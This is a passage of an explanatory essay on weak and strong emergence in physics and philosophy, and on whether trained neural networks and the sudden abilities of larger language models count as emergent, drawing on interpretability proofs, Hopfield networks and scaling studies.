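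It is hard to show that something meets Bedau's definition, because one has to establish that no short-cut exists, and failing to find one is not enough. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no single method can tell, for every pattern, whether it will grow forever. A particular pattern could still have a short-cut, though. Bedau also allows weaker and stronger versions of his notion. In a weaker version, a short-cut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. In a stronger one, only a simulation would work, and the simulation is infeasible or infinite.

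He also wants to show that large-scale explanations can stand on their own even when the parts determine everything. If a disorderly pattern happens to emit six gliders in a row, the only explanation is the combined history of its cells. A glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, might produce an identical stream. The histories of its cells explain that stream too, but they leave out that the pattern is a gun and that many other guns with different cells would have produced the same stream. The large-scale explanation would have remained true if the details had been different, a feature it shares with Laughlin's protectorates.

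### A test in terms of states and laws

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, also want to avoid talk of novelty and surprise. They compare two theories of the same system, each with a set of possible states and a rule for how states change. Let a be a state in the detailed theory, let E_micro and E_macro be the two rules for moving forward by a fixed time, and let Φ be the coarse-graining that turns a detailed state into a summary. The large-scale theory emerges from the detailed one if

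Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

One way to predict a system's large-scale behaviour is to let the detailed system evolve and then summarise it. Another is to summarise the system first and then apply the large-scale rule to the summary. If both give the same result, one can discard the detail at the start without changing the prediction.

For example, suppose a spring joins two balls of equal mass on a frictionless track. One is at 0 metres and moving at 1 metre per second, and the other is at 10 metres and moving at 3 metres per second in the same direction. Suppose the summary is the midpoint, 5 metres, and the average velocity, 2 metres per second. The large-scale rule moves the midpoint by 2 metres each second, so after one second it is at 7 metres. Working out the full motion of both balls and then taking the midpoint also gives 7, because the spring pushes or pulls equally hard on both.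 Now suppose the summary is the position and velocity of the left-hand ball alone. Two detailed states can agree on these but differ in how far the spring is stretched, so the ball will move differently in each. No rule that uses only this summary can be right for both, so the test fails.

Carroll and Parola require Φ to stay the same over time, because otherwise one could keep adjusting it until the two sides of the equation agreed. They allow the equation to hold only approximately and within some range of conditions. Fluid mechanics, for instance, applies only when there are many particles. With these allowances, the test expresses in symbols the requirements for an effective theory that can predict changes over time.

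They call anything that passes the test type-0, or featureless, emergence. The detailed theory does not have to describe separate parts. In quantum mechanics, for example, particles generally share one wavefunction that does not split into a piece for each particle. When it very nearly does split, and each piece is compact, the particles' average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws.

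In type 1, or local, emergence, both theories describe parts, and each large part consists of its own group of small ones. For example, the Earth's centre of mass depends only on the Earth's particles. Carroll and Parola divide this type by the length of the shortest computer program that carries out the coarse-graining. Emergence is direct if a compact formula is enough, such as adding up molecular motions to get a pressure. Rizi classes temperature as local and direct on this basis. Emergence is incompressible if the program needs a list of which detailed states count, and Carroll and Parola classify the glider this way. That label seems too strong, since sixteen five-cell patterns cover every glider in every position of its cycle, but they say the distinction is a matter of degree. It also differs from Bedau's distinction, which depends on how long it takes to derive the future rather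 than how long it takes to specify the coarse-graining.

Type 2 emergence is nonlocal. The large-scale theory contains things that depend on many scattered parts, or that influence one another across distances that are large in the detailed theory. For example, nobody can point to the group of atoms that makes up a treaty between two countries, but the state of all the parts still determines whether the treaty exists.

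Types 0, 1 and 2 are all weak. In each, someone with the detailed state, the detailed rule and Φ could use a computer to calculate the large-scale behaviour. In type 3, which they call augmented and regard as close to strong emergence, the large-scale theory has an extra variable that the detailed state doesn't fix. One detailed state can then correspond to several large-scale states, so Φ no longer gives a single large-scale state.

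### The objection to strong emergence

Carroll and Parola find strong emergence hard to make sense of. Suppose physicists have an accurate theory of electrons and other particles, and use it to predict what those particles will do in a brain. If the predictions are correct, the brain's behaviour follows from its parts and is only weakly emergent. If they are wrong, the theory is wrong inside brains, or at least incomplete, and physicists should correct it. Neither case combines a correct theory of the parts with behaviour that the theory does not imply.

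Type 3 is their attempt to describe a consistent form of strong emergence. The extra variables would have no influence when only a few particles interact, as in most tests of physical theories, but would begin to matter in certain large systems. A theory could then pass every laboratory test and still fail to describe a brain. They see no reason in known physics to expect this and many reasons to doubt it.

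The objection is convincing for behaviour, but less so for consciousness. Chalmers distinguishes a new quality from new behaviour, and describes a view in which every electron in a brain does exactly what physics predicts, while experience is a further fact that physics does not imply. That view avoids the objection, but it gives experience no influence on the electrons. We don't need to settle this to understand a magnet or a superconductor, because the dispute in those cases is entirely about behaviour.

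People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a case of emergence is strong or weak. In one hypothetical case, electrons obey an extra law only when atoms are arranged as they are in a brain, and the arrangement alone determines when the law applies. Carroll and Parola would call this type 2, and so weak, because the state of the particles still determines what happens. Chalmers would call it strong, because the ordinary laws of particles would not be enough to predict it.

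### Three dissents

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, argues that emergent behaviour can be deduced from a theory of the parts. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel, meaning that the theory of the parts has no such behaviour, and robust, meaning that it stays the same under different assumptions about the parts. He defines reduction as deducing one theory from another, using definitions that link their vocabularies. A valid deduction adds no content, so it is unclear how anyone could deduce something novel. Butterfield answers that one can first take a limit, such as letting the number of parts go to infinity, and then deduce behaviour that no finite system shows. The magnet's perfectly sharp transition is both emergent and reduced in this sense, since it appears only in the infinite limit but physicists derive it from the same model of spins. Butterfield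 doesn't claim that his definitions are the only good ones, and he accepts Bedau's as another legitimate sense of the word.

Another objection is that emergence should be defined by what things can do, whereas deduction concerns what people can know. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Someone's thirst makes her reach for a glass of water. Her thirst depends on a brain state that is already enough to move her arm, so the thirst seems to make no causal difference. Wilson argues that the thirst can be both real and effective in only two ways. If it is strongly emergent, it has at least one power that the brain state lacks, and some physical events then have no sufficient physical cause. If it is weakly emergent, it has some of the brain state's powers but not all of them. She would still have reached for the water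 if a different brain state had underlain the same thirst, so the thirst corresponds to what those states have in common.

Wilson's weak emergence, like Butterfield's, is compatible with deduction, but she also defends strong emergence. Unlike Chalmers, she finds the existing arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent unsuccessful, though she argues that there is good reason to think some free will is strongly emergent. Her preferred account of strong emergence involves a new, nonphysical fundamental interaction. This account meets Carroll and Parola's objection by accepting one side of it, that physics is incomplete in some complex systems. The account then needs evidence that such an interaction exists.

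Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, doubts that anyone can separate strong from weak emergence. He ran the Game of Life on a 201 by 201 grid with joined edges, starting from random patterns at 101 densities, with 30 runs of 5,000 ticks at each density. When between about 7 and 70 per cent of the cells were alive at the start, the great majority of runs ended with about 2.9 per cent alive. He reports that a model built from the cell rules alone failed to predict this result, although population models he fitted to the runs afterwards could reproduce it.

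A simple calculation shows how badly such a model can do. Suppose each cell is alive with probability p, whatever its neighbours are doing, which is much the same simplification that Weiss made for the magnet. A cell will be alive at the next tick if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive itself and exactly two of them are. There are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight and 28 ways to choose two, so the density at the next tick is

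56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶

This equals p at about 0.37, and a population that starts at 30 per cent should move towards that value. The prediction is more than ten times too high because blocks, gliders and other patterns soon make each cell's state depend heavily on its neighbours.

Schmickl calls a property strongly emergent when no consistent model built from the parts can explain and predict it, and he thinks researchers should assume a property is strongly emergent until someone produces such a model. Patterns cause the failure, and people usually count patterns as weakly emergent, so he concludes that weak and strong emergence can be parts of one feedback loop and may be impossible to separate. This conclusion depends on his unusual definition. Each of his 3,030 runs derives the final density from the cell rules and a starting pattern, so the density is deducible in Chalmers's sense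 and a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's. The experiment does show that someone can know every rule and still have no usable theory of even a simple average.

### Where Laughlin belongs

Laughlin's writing gives some support to each of the three things he could mean. He and Pines count the numbers needed to store a wavefunction to argue that the calculation would take too much memory. This limits real computers, but a being with unlimited memory could do the calculation, so the result would still be weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition. The argument resembles Bedau's stronger version, in which only a simulation would work and nobody can carry it out.

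The locked room example is about discovery, since a law may follow from the equations even if nobody would think to look for it. Bedau gives an example from a variant of the Game of Life in which a live cell survives only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few shapes that stay still or blink. One random pattern on a 50 by 50 square, with 30 per cent of its cells alive, had settled by the fourteenth tick. Bedau says that people learn this law by watching runs, although the update rule alone determines what the cells do.

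Laughlin and Pines go further when they write that no deductive link exists between the atoms and effects such as the flux quantum. Taken literally, this means that the equation does not entail these effects at all, which would be strong emergence. Their arguments don't show this. The argument from exactness counts only against approximate calculations. The effects also survive changes to the equation, but this shows only that many different equations would lead to them. Each of those equations could still entail the effects, just as any two odd numbers entail an even sum.

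Laughlin and Pines also never suggest that electrons in a superconductor disobey the Schrödinger equation or need an extra law of Broad's kind. They describe symmetry breaking as something electrons do while obeying the equation. Leggett supports the same conclusion by noting that Laughlin endorses reductionism in his own preface. Laughlin's position is then close to that of Rizi, who calls reductionism insufficient but not wrong. The texts therefore best support the claim about discovery, and the amount of calculation required is one reason for it. Laughlin overstates his case where he implies that the laws are not entailed.

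This makes his emergence weak, but it doesn't fit Bedau's definition very well. Nobody can simulate a superconductor atom by atom, but once physicists know that the electron pairs share a single wave, they can derive the flux quantum exactly in a few lines, without any simulation. By contrast, anyone with a computer can simulate the R pentomino, but no shorter theory of it is known. Butterfield's definition suits the superconductor better, because the effect is novel compared with what single atoms do and robust against changes in the material.

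## Which kind of emergence can a trained network have?

Anyone with the right computer can check that a trained network's behaviour follows from its weights. Running the network's program with the weights, the input text and the seed gives the output. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice the program makes when it picks tokens. A strongly emergent behaviour could not be deduced even from all this, so the network would have to print something other than what its arithmetic gives, and an engineer who saw that would look for a faulty chip.

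The argument also applies to abilities, because an ability is a fact about many outputs. For example, there are 900 three-digit numbers, so someone could test whether a network can add any two of them, when asked in a fixed wording, by running it on all 810,000 ordered pairs and counting the correct answers.

The same argument is less secure in physics, because the laws of the parts are themselves conjectures. Carroll and Parola had to allow for an unknown variable that begins to matter only in large systems. In a network, people wrote the laws. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so when predictions fail, it is usually because nobody can make sense of the system, and less often because the theory doesn't match reality.

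The program has to include the order of the operations, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the computer adds first. Chips that split a long sum among many processors may add in a different order each time, so the same weights and seed can give slightly different outputs. The micro-description is then missing the order of addition, and recording that order would make the output deducible again.

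Chalmers allows one possible exception, which is experience. If experience depends on extra laws of nature, as he believes, someone who knew every weight and activation still could not deduce whether the network had any. She could predict every sentence it printed about its feelings, because those are outputs, so the exception doesn't affect anything interpretability researchers measure. In his 1990 note, Chalmers lists connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among the systems whose high-level behaviour one can deduce, perhaps with great difficulty.

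### Deducible from what?

People still often write that a network's abilities are irreducible. Whether they are right depends on what they want to deduce the abilities from, which could be the workings of a single neuron, the trained weights, or the training set-up and data.

Knowing how a single neuron works is not enough to predict what a network will do. For example, a neuron might add two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if the sum is above a threshold. It computes "and" if the threshold is 1.5 and "or" if the threshold is 0.5. Someone who knows only that it adds and compares cannot tell which it computes, let alone what a billion such neurons will do together. But this failure is uninteresting because it comes from missing information, just as the rules of the Game of Life don't imply a glider without a starting pattern.

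The trained weights contain the missing arrangement, and every output follows from them.

The training set-up and data are also enough, provided they include the initial weights, the training texts in order, the learning rule, the random draws and the machine's arithmetic. Repeating the training with all of these fixed gives the same weights. In practice, this "deduction" means training the network, and nobody knows a general way to avoid that. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), an article about using networks as models of the brain, says there is probably no short-cut and compares training with the Game of Life. A looser description, such as "a large network trained on web text", leaves out information that the deduction needs.

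Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, moves between these bases in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that networks have genuine emergent properties, like those of other complex systems in nature, and that nobody can derive them from the micro-level. He says we cannot get analytically from the behaviour of each neuron to the abilities of the whole model, or back. This is true, for the uninteresting reason above, if "behaviour" means the rule a neuron follows. But he is wrong if it means what every neuron does on a given input, because the neurons of the last layer produce the output, so a full record of the neurons contains it.

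He then says that nobody can predict from the training data what a model will learn. This is largely true in practice, but it concerns training and doesn't support the claim about neurons. He concedes the point for the trained weights, the basis that matters most for strong emergence. A network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, giving the same output for the same input.

Elsewhere Havlík writes that even a detailed description of each neuron's activity would not, in principle, let anyone deduce how a network generalises. That contradicts the concession unless he counts only deductions that are short or easy to follow. He probably means something like this, because he keeps asking for an "analytical" derivation and suggests that Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation" may apply to networks. Bedau uses that phrase to define weak emergence, so Havlík's genuine emergence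 looks like the weak kind, and he has given no reason to think that a network has any other.

He also contrasts networks with conventional programs, whose rules supposedly let us check a result in advance. But a network is also a program, and no general method predicts what an arbitrary conventional program will do without running it. The difference is that the programmer of a conventional program usually knows what each step is for.

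### The change of 10⁻¹⁰

Havlík's most striking evidence comes from Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). They trained many copies of a network, letting one source of randomness vary at a time, and measured how much the final accuracy differed between copies. They found that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can produce about as much variation as the other sources, including completely new random initial weights.

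This result is about the start of training. Havlík takes it to mean that a negligible change in a neuron's weight can significantly affect the whole network, but trained networks are often much less sensitive than that. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) rounded the weights of a small network to a limited set of values and found that it still worked, which matches earlier experience with large networks.

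The experiment also depends on training being deterministic. Summers and Dinneen could isolate the effect of one weight because they had fixed everything else. Havlík himself accepts this determinism, comparing networks with the weather, which is chaotic but follows deterministic laws.

A system can be extremely sensitive to small changes and still follow simple large-scale laws. A slight push to one molecule of a gas soon alters the paths of all the others, but the temperature stays the same. Something similar may be true of training. Summers and Dinneen put the ratio of the change in final accuracy to the change in initial weights at 2.6 × 10⁸. At that ratio, changing the initial weights by 10⁻¹⁰ changes accuracy by 0.026, which is under three percentage points even if accuracy is measured from 0 to 1. The altered networks may end up with very different weights, but they perform about equally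 well.

### Is any account shorter than running the network?

We can run a network without understanding it. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman: we understand a system if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. If we could predict how water flows only by solving the equations of fluid motion on a computer, we would not claim to understand flow. The equivalent test for a network is whether we can predict something about its behaviour without running it.

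Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has studied simple programs since the 1980s, doubts that this is possible in general. His reason is computational irreducibility, the absence of any shortcut, which Bedau's definition of weak emergence also requires. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that the idea is too strict if it means that one must go through exactly the same states as the system. For example, one could run the Game of Life with "live" and "dead" swapped throughout and swap them back at the end, which passes through different states but saves no work. It is more useful to define irreducibility as the absence of any faster method.

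Wolfram experimented with grids he calls rule arrays, in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. The choice of rule at each place and time stands in for an adjustable weight. He changed one randomly chosen rule at a time and kept the change unless it made things worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps, and the procedure reached it easily. Different runs found different solutions, most of them complicated, and most seemed to work only by chance. A simple solution exists that uses the second rule in just one well-chosen place, but the procedure usually did not find it.

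He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones were lying about. We therefore can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He also thinks that a system people can understand in advance has to be reducible, so it cannot use the full power of computation. But he says every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where simpler laws hold, and he thinks the laws of physics describe such pockets.

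The experiment is good evidence that a search rewarding only results will often miss the tidy solution, but weaker evidence that the untidy solutions have no shorter description. Wolfram judges them largely by how complicated their pictures look, and says only that we can "expect" the processes to be irreducible. His concept of irreducibility also fits a single step of a language model poorly, because it concerns processes that can go on for any number of steps, while a typical language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. It applies better to generating long texts, where every new token becomes part of the next input.

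### Proofs that use the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowing a mechanism shortens a derivation. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had a different random start. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

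The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer's attention step gives each position in the input a share and passes on an average weighted by those shares. In these networks, the share depends on the size of the number and hardly at all on its place in the list. Each increase of one in the number multiplies its share by about 3.4, so a 40 among three 39s gets 53 per cent of the total. The network copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so the largest number becomes its answer.

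One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Knowing the mechanism allows shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers is also right on the more varied sequences related to them, which leaves far fewer cases to check. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts every input it has not settled as an error.

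| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism, best version | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Use the whole mechanism, with a cruder estimate of one error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. Someone who only runs every input would have to look up all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

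The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every input, and gives up less than five percentage points. So the question of how often a network is right over all inputs has a shorter account for at least one kind of network. Finding the network's answer to a single input would still require running it. The description isn't much shorter than the network either. These transformers have 8,320 weights, about 2¹³, and the most compact explanation leaves about 2¹² numbers to look up.

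The same explanation fitted all 151 networks, although their weights differed, much as one explanation covers many of Bedau's glider guns. The result also shows that one of Wolfram's pockets can contain what a network was trained to do. Wolfram had worried that people might learn nothing about the information processing inside from the regularities they find. The attention scores form a table of 4,096 entries, and one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of it.

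The method has trouble with small irregularities that nobody can explain. When Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices with simple approximations, the actual combined error was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine, and the resulting estimate was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

Physicists mostly avoid this problem by not requiring guarantees. A thousand independent errors of size 1 could add up to 1,000, but they typically add up to about 32, and the theory of gases relies on typical values like this. It doesn't rule out all the air in a room collecting in one half. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might likewise replace worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case. This would make the study of networks more like statistical physics, but it would give up the certainty that made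 proofs attractive for safety.

Later work has extended the method slowly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) dealt with the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that the 151 transformers lacked. The task was addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Earlier researchers had worked out the overall algorithm but treated the MLP as a black box. The paper explained the MLP's computation as numerical integration, which finds the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips, and gave a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. A checking program receives the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation lets it establish a higher guarantee with less computation.

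*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a real but small language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Writing proofs by hand is impractical at that size, so the researchers used a crosscoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. In principle, a crosscoder can be turned into a proof automatically. The proof goes through the model layer by layer, limiting the error at each layer to at most a constant times the previous layer's error, plus a new error that arises when several features act on the same neuron. If the constant were 2, an early error could grow a thousandfold in ten layers. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

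Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder made the features easier to separate. In one layer, keeping only the most important feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This doesn't yet settle whether a compact account of a large model exists.

Researchers can also predict only some of a network's properties before training it. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, scaling laws allow them to extrapolate a network's final loss, the average penalty on its predictions, from its size, data and computation, even for networks larger than any trained so far. This is a commercially important pocket of reducibility. But researchers often cannot use existing theory to predict when a network will perform well on new kinds of input, or when a slight, deliberate change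 to an input will cause an error.

### How networks differ from matter

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as gases and crystals, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. In knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes largely from a complex environment, and learning or evolution has adjusted the parts individually to fit it. Randomly shuffling a language model's weights would therefore make it produce nonsense, whereas exchanging two molecules of the same kind in a gas changes nothing.

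Chalmers drew a similar line in his 1990 note. He was reluctant to call a COBOL program's behaviour emergent, because a programmer had put the complexity in. He thought networks were different because they combine simple units in simple ways. Krakauer and colleagues' reasoning implies that a trained language model is closer to the COBOL program than Chalmers supposed. Its units are simple, but the way it combines them is not, because it depends on billions of separately adjusted weights.

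None of this makes a network's behaviour strongly emergent, but it does limit what one can borrow from physics. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do that. If a language model writes good French, the obvious explanation is that it was trained on French text, and this explanation need not involve a law of large numbers. Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training copies the structure of the environment into the network piece by piece, so that the network contains no coarse-grained model. They don't claim that language models have reached that point. They accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, but they ask for evidence of it from inside the network.

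Such evidence is much easier to get from a network than from any of Laughlin's materials. Nobody can record the state of every electron in a superconductor, change one of them and restart the sample from exactly the same state. A researcher with a network's weights can do the equivalent as often as she likes. For example, Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, which confirmed that the networks did not need it. The closest thing in physics is an experiment on a simulated magnet.

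Good access to a system does not give researchers a theory of it, as Schmickl's runs of the Game of Life showed. There are also far too many possible experiments to run them all. Even 8,320 weights form about 35 million pairs, so a researcher needs some idea of what to change before starting.

### Collective laws when every part is different

Physicists have an answer to the objection that a network's parts are all different, because they also study disordered matter. The spin glass that inspired Hopfield obeys collective laws even though each pair of spins has its own coupling, with some couplings favouring alignment and others favouring opposite directions.

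Hopfield's memory model shows how this can happen. In its usual modern form it has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. To store P patterns, one sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over all P patterns. Each neuron then repeatedly adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

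When the network is already in one of its stored patterns, the total input to each neuron is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus interference from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the interference is a sum of many small terms with mixed signs, and its typical size is √(P/N) for P patterns and N neurons. The neuron takes the wrong value only if the interference is larger than 1 and opposite in sign to the correct value. With one pattern for every ten neurons, this happens to about 8 neurons in 10,000 at the first update. With one for every two neurons, it happens to about 8 in 100, and the errors can then spread.

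A different set of patterns gives different weights, but in a large network the error rate depends only on P/N. This simple law with one summary variable holds even though the designer has set every weight individually to fit the patterns. Krakauer and colleagues list this type of memory as an example of knowledge-in emergence, so they and the physicists agree that individual adjustment does not rule out collective laws.

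Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, argues that ideas from disordered systems also apply to training. A network's loss depends on all its weights, just as the energy of a physical system depends on the positions of all its particles. With billions of weights, training is very unlikely to get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse, because the loss would have to rise in every direction at once. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of this for only 1,000 directions would be about one in 10³⁰¹. Real directions are not independent, and Ganguli says only that the idea may play a key role in explaining why training succeeds. The argument doesn't depend on what any particular weight does.

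For trained language models, Ganguli's essay proposes a research programme more than it reports a result. He hopes for a hierarchy of coarse-grained descriptions, each trading accuracy for simplicity, and says we have barely any scientific understanding of what these systems can do or where they fail. Hopfield's case is also easier than that of language models because the calculation above assumes random patterns, and human language is far from random.

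The law for Hopfield's network gives how many patterns the network can store reliably, but not which patterns it has stored. Finding those requires examining the weights or running the network. Many questions people have about a language model, such as whether it will give dangerous advice in a particular situation, are more like asking which patterns a Hopfield network has stored.

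## Are sudden new abilities in larger models phase transitions?

A Hopfield network recalls its patterns reliably only if it has enough neurons for them. Many researchers have claimed that language models similarly lack some abilities until they reach a certain size, when those abilities appear suddenly. The claim in its current form comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to Anderson's *More Is Different*, and they call the change a phase transition.

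Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. Three-digit addition is the best-known case. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives the scores for GPT-3, a family of models OpenAI released in 2020. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (essentially weights) got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

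### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

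| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it becomes about 350 times as likely to get a whole ten-token answer right. A small test makes this improvement look more sudden, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each question correctly will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

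The GPT-3 scores fit this account quite well. If we treat a three-digit answer as three independent tokens and take the first score as 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, the cube roots of the scores give accuracies per digit of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Accuracy per digit then rises by about 0.19 per doubling of model size between the first two models and 0.13 between the last two, so it improves more slowly over the stretch where the published curve rises steeply.

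Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact-match scoring, the ability to give long answers appeared suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match.

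"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, either exact match or whether the model gave the right option the highest probability. BIG-Bench has about 40 metrics, and researchers had tested about 10 model families, so there were roughly 88,000 combinations of task, metric and family. Some of those will look like jumps by chance.

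Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but their experiments don't depend on it. They also say that language models may still have some emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still flat. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

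An all-or-nothing score can also be the one that matters in practice. A program with one wrong character may not run, so a model that steadily gets more characters right could suddenly become much more useful, even without a sudden change in the network.

### Plotting ability against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looks for jumps that remain under a continuous score. It plots ability against training loss, the average penalty on next-token predictions, instead of model size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and did 28 smaller runs on fewer tokens. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same 12 tests for every model.

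Models with equal losses did about equally well, even when one was small and had trained for a long time and the other was large and had trained briefly. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model performed at about the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the correct token.

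For the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they used a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the right option. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It began to improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives a random option 100 per cent averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75.

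So scoring rules do not explain every flat stretch, although Du and colleagues tried the continuous scores on only two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their curves bend at the threshold instead of jumping. This is much less dramatic than the addition example, but closer to how a magnet behaves, since its magnetisation grows continuously from zero.

### Different seeds give different curves

Most plots of ability against model size show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the training data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

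At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes. One seed could therefore show a sudden jump as size increased, while another showed a nearly steady rise. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs changed gradually, except for one step between two and three layers.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest penalty on any token in the answer. This counts against the view that a better metric always removes the jump, and against the view that an ability becomes available at the size where it first shows up. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (the parallel units of a transformer's attention step), when most runs still failed. Networks with one layer failed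 at any width.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from Qwen2.5, an open model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero, and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 performed at around that level or better. All copies of a model three times as large did so with only the 10 per cent mixture.

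The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the test questions, whereas the training loss formed a single smooth peak. This is useful evidence from a real language model, but it is limited because the experiment reset two layers instead of training from scratch. The clusters also mainly separate copies that learned the answer format from copies that did not.

In a third experiment, the networks turned statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero, so the larger networks were more consistent but did not all follow the same rule.

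Two clusters with a shifting balance resemble boiling more than the loss of magnetism. Near its boiling point, a small sample may be liquid or vapour but is rarely in between. The range of temperatures where both are likely narrows as the sample grows. Zhao and colleagues don't establish this narrowing for networks, so their clusters are only suggestive of a phase transition.

### Applying the physicist's criteria

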